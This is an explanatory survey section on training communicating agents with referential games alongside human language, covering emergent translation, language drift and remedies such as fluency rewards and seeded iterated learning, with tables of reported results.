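In weight transfer and corpus transfer, the agents finish the game before any model sees human text. Other researchers also train the agents on human sentences, so that the messages can be in English or German and the game adds a second training signal. The agents might then learn things from the game that they wouldn't learn from imitation, such as which details a listener needs. This approach has brought small gains in translation and clearer ones in describing pictures to people. But agents trained only to succeed at the game tend to stop using words in their human senses, a problem called language drift, and much of the research is about preventing it.

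### Two early experiments

Havrylov and Titov tried two ways of bringing English into their game with 127 distractors. The first used only the statistics of English. They trained a language model on captions for half of their training images, then trained the agents on the other half. A penalty based on KL divergence pushed the speaker's choice of symbols towards the language model's predictions.

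Success fell from 95.65 to 52.51 percent. A separate listener that learned from real captions also scored 52.51 percent. The paper describes the two rates as "similar", so the match to two decimal places could be a copying error. Either way, imitating captions lowers success, because people write captions to describe a photograph, not to distinguish it from 127 others.

The penalty didn't make the messages understandable, since nothing connected the words to their usual meanings. The speaker could have used "red" for blue things. The messages did become more like human captions in one respect. With the penalty, removing the most important symbol lowered the listener's probability for the target by 0.258 on average, which is closer to the drop for captions than to the drop without the penalty.

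In the second experiment, the speaker learned what the words meant by practising captions on a quarter of the training images, and it played the game on the rest. Adding the game barely changed its caption scores. BLEU stayed at 19.5, and CIDEr went from 59.4 to 59.0. However, a caption that distinguishes one picture from others may not resemble the reference captions, as Havrylov and Titov point out, so the captions could have improved without raising these scores.

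### Translating by way of pictures

In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, Lee and colleagues used the game to train agents to translate without any translated sentences. For example, one agent might speak English and the other Japanese. Each learns to caption pictures in its own language, and no training picture has captions in both. The English speaker describes a picture, and the Japanese speaker has to choose between that picture and one distractor. They also swap roles.

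To win, the Japanese speaker must learn to represent an English message the same way as the picture it describes. It can then translate an English sentence by reading it and writing a Japanese caption from the resulting representation, as if that representation came from a picture.

The first test used single words for 500 concepts in six languages. The agents' first choice of translation was correct 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.0 percent for the best method that only compared photographs. The table gives BLEU scores for whole sentences.

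| Direction | Best baseline | Agents with frozen speakers | Best agents | Trained on translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, translated captions | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 17.2 |
| German to English, translated captions | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| English to German, independent captions | 13.5 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| German to English, independent captions | 18.5 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
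| English to Japanese | 33.1 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| Japanese to English | 23.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 28.4 |

The strongest baselines used human captions to learn to represent sentences and pictures in a common space, without exchanging messages. The best agents beat these baselines by 0.8 to 2.2 points but scored lower than an ordinary translation system trained on translated sentences.

The speakers may not have needed to learn from the game. In the "frozen speakers" version, they learned to write captions beforehand and stayed fixed during the game, so only the listeners learned from playing. This version still beat every baseline. Lee and colleagues suggest that the listeners benefited from reading a larger and more varied set of descriptions than the human captions provided. When the game could change every part of a pretrained speaker, scores were lower than with frozen speakers in all six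 directions.

The researchers also trained a community of three agents, who spoke English, German and French. The score for translation from German to English rose from 5.4 to 7.2 BLEU, but the speakers in this community learned from twice as many captions. With the same number of captions as before, the score was 5.6.

### A multilingual model plays the game

Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, started from a much stronger model. They used mBART, a Transformer pretrained on text in 25 languages, and adapted it to translate between English and Chinese, German, Nepali or Sinhala. Their baseline used only back-translation, or training on the model's own translations. The more successful of two versions with the game had three stages:

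1. For 2,048 steps, mBART's decoder learns to write English captions for photographs, and its encoder learns to pick the photograph that matches a caption.
2. For another 2,048 steps, the model plays the game. The encoder reads an English caption, and the decoder writes a message in either English or the other language, chosen at random. The encoder then reads the message and picks the photograph from 16 candidates.
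3. The model trains on back-translation for 8,192 steps, as many as the baseline.

The second stage uses straight-through Gumbel-Softmax to pass the gradient through the message. A penalty keeps the message close to the predictions of a separate language model, and a filter blocks words that are rare in the chosen language. Since messages in both languages have to identify the same photographs, the game should encourage the model to represent equivalent sentences in similar ways.

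In the other version, the decoder describes the photograph without seeing a caption. The table averages BLEU over both translation directions. The researchers ran everything three times and based their main results on the best run.

| Language | Back-translation only, best run | Game from photographs, best run | Game from captions, best run | Back-translation only, mean | Game from captions, mean |
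|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.90 | 15.30 | 15.58 | 14.69 | 10.37 |
| German | 22.39 | 21.93 | 22.42 | 22.32 | 22.14 |
| Nepali | 3.60 | 3.43 | 4.14 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Sinhala | 2.95 | 0.04 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 1.95 |

The game from captions improved the best translation score for all four languages but lowered the mean score for all four. The largest percentage gain in best score, 15 percent for Nepali, was about half a point. The mean was slightly lower for German and much lower for the other three languages, because 4 of their 9 runs collapsed to almost zero. None of the baseline runs collapsed.

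A team could easily recognise the failed runs and discard them, so the mean is a strict measure. Even so, only the Chinese result looks fairly secure. Both successful Chinese runs beat all three baseline runs, whereas the Nepali gain depends on the one run that didn't collapse. The game and captions together took less than an hour of computing, compared with at least 24 hours for back-translation, so researchers could repeat these early stages quickly if they could detect a collapse before back-translation.

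The version that started from photographs did worse than the baseline for three of the four languages. Downey and colleagues think this is because the decoder learned to work from representations of photographs, but in translation it has to work from the encoder's representations of text. Starting from captions avoids this mismatch.

The experiments don't show how much of any gain came from the game, because the baseline had no training on captions. Follow-up tests changed the image network or the order of training, but none included caption training without the game.

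### How language drifts

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) introduces a game in which drift is easy to measure. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates the English into German. Both agents first learn from translated talks, then train on image captions with the sole goal of producing a correct German sentence. This is closer to a reconstruction game than a referential one, but the English message plays the same role.

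After this practice, one speaker used "punk" to mean "child". It wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the English reference captions contained "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. The listener still translated a sentence about a "punk" on a rock into correct German about a child, and the change in meaning did not harm the agents' score.

Lee and colleagues tried adding two rewards, one for fluency, scored by a language model, and one for messages that a separate network could match to the right picture. The fluency figures here are for a language model trained on COCO captions.

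| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Game, only the listener learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Game, both learn | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Game and picture reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Game and fluency reward | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Game and both rewards | 26.2 | 27.9 |

The game alone improved the German by 8 points and worsened the English by 15. Freezing the speaker prevented drift but reduced the improvement in German. The fluency reward prevented most of the drift and also produced better German than the game alone, perhaps because it stopped the speaker from searching through messages that were nothing like English.

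A fluency reward can't ensure that a sentence means the right thing, because a speaker could earn it with a grammatical sentence about democracy when the subject is elephants. The picture reward is meant to address this, and adding it improved the English by 1 to 2 points, depending on the language model's training text. Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" in the messages of agents trained with both rewards.

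### Which should come first?

Researchers often suggest that agents should invent a language first and learn a human one afterwards. *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared this order with the reverse. In self-play, the agents play the game with each other, and in supervision, they imitate examples of the target language. One game used abstract objects and an artificial target language, and the other used photographs and English captions.

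In both games, agents made better use of a fixed number of examples when they learned from all of them before any self-play. Lowe and colleagues give three reasons. Agents have difficulty establishing a code from scratch, the code they establish usually differs from the target language, and later supervision only partly corrects it.

A simple case illustrates the third problem. Suppose red is "a", blue is "b" and green is "c" in the target language, and the agents have only one example, the word for red. If they play first, they might settle on "b" for red, "a" for blue and "c" for green. Learning the example then changes red to "a", but blue is still "a", so the agents can no longer distinguish the two colours. If they learn the example first, self-play encourages them to find different words for blue and green. They may still swap those two words, because success at the game doesn't depend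 on which word people use for which colour.

The problem remained even when the invented languages had an ideal structure. Lowe and colleagues created 50 artificial languages that were just as regular as the target but assigned the words differently. To reach 95 percent accuracy, an agent prepared on these languages needed three times as many examples as one prepared by a group of agents that had first learned the real examples.

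These results suggest that when human examples are available, playing the game before learning from them is a poor way to use them. They don't contradict the benefits of pretraining on an emergent language. Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues compared such pretraining with no pretraining, and their models had to learn a new vocabulary anyway, so they had fewer old word meanings to correct.

In the game with photographs, alternating between supervision and self-play worked much better than supervision followed by one long period of self-play. Each round of self-play usually made the agents worse at English, but the next round of supervision more than made up for the loss. Alternating also beat supervision alone, with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Lowe and colleagues compare self-play to a safeguard against overfitting, because it rules out some of the codes that fit the examples but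 would fail in the game.

### Learning from a drifting teacher

Alternating or mixing in human examples works only as well as the examples allow. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a method that needs human text only at the start. It takes a pretrained agent, called the student, and repeats three steps:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the game for a while.
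2. Have the teacher produce messages for many inputs.
3. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages.

The teacher learns to play better, but its English also begins to drift. The student imitates the teacher only briefly, so it should pick up regular patterns more easily than odd ones. A separate language model usually assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, which supports this explanation.

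Lu and colleagues tested the method on the French-English-German game and compared it with adding a weighted loss on human translations to the game loss. A higher weight puts more emphasis on the human text.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Game only | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Game and human text, weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| Game and human text, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
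| Game and human text, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German and preserved the English, but it beat a well-chosen mixture by only 0.9 points in German and did slightly worse in English. People who compared the English translations preferred both methods to the game alone, with no statistically significant preference between the two. Both still produced nonsense for some rare words, and drift resumed as soon as the researchers stopped the iterations and continued with the game.

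*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), by the same group, found a bigger difference in longer runs. The mixture's English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and giving the human text more weight only delayed this. At about the same point, the gradients from the game and from the human text began to point in opposite directions, although this doesn't prove that the conflict caused the collapse. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its agents became worse at predicting real human translations. Adding human text to the teacher's training, while the student only imitated the teacher, avoided the collapse and reduced this decline.

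### Choosing among fluent captions

Drift matters most when people have to understand the messages. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested this with human listeners in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. The speaker saw two similar cartoon scenes and described one of them. Their preferred method left a trained captioning model unchanged. The model proposed 20 captions, and a second component learned from the game to choose the one most likely to identify the target.

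The table shows success on difficult pairs, where chance is 50 percent. The "trained partner" is the listener that learned alongside the speaker.

| Speaker | Trained partner | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Invented language | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model alone | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model, then game | 82% | 62% |
| Same, with a penalty for drift | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning and game together | 94% | 71% |
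| Choice among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |
| Human caption chosen to fit only the target | 73% | 87% |

Training the captioning model on the game improved success with the trained partner but made the messages less useful to people. Leaving the model unchanged and choosing among its captions raised human success from 78 to 86 percent, almost as high as with well-chosen human captions. This is good evidence that a speaker can learn from the game what to mention, provided the game doesn't also change how the speaker uses words. The method works only if the captioning model proposes at least one suitable caption.

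Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down. In semantic drift, words change meaning, as "punk" did. In pragmatic drift, the agents give a sentence a further meaning that people don't share, even though the sentence is correct English and true of the picture. In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. Its trained partner still picked the right scene, but a person could only guess.

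To isolate this third kind, the researchers restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target. When training could change only the speaker's choice of caption, success was 88 percent with the trained partner and 92 percent with people. When training could also change both agents' vision networks, success rose to 96 percent with the partner but fell to 88 percent with people. Checking the messages for grammar and accuracy would not have detected this problem, because people had written all of them to describe the target.

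One remedy is to replace the partner with a fixed listener trained on human captions. This raised human success from 69 to 75 percent for the captioning model trained with a drift penalty, but lowered it from 71 to 68 percent for the speaker that learned captioning and the game together.

### Large models as players

Recent vision-language models already know English, so researchers can use the game to explore what languages the models can invent on request. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes prompting models such as GPT-4o to invent a private language and then use it in a referential game. Whether playing makes the models better at human language is a separate question.

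*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) uses success in a game as a reward for training language models, but replaces the pictures with text. Captions in most image datasets are short and concrete, while a text-only game can expose the model to abstract ideas and complex sentences. This could extend the game to language that pictures don't cover, such as the abstract sentences that Lee and colleagues' picture-based translators struggled with.

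*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports a clear benefit for human listeners. Vision-language models often give unnecessary details and still fail to identify the target. The researchers trained these models as speakers, basing the reward on a listener model's estimates of where a person would look while taking in the description. Human listeners' success rose from 75.2 to as much as 80.0 percent, while the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0. However, the game directly trains the skill that improved. Downey and colleagues' experiments with mBART more closely test whether playing helps a large pretrained model with a different task, and they found small and unreliable gains.
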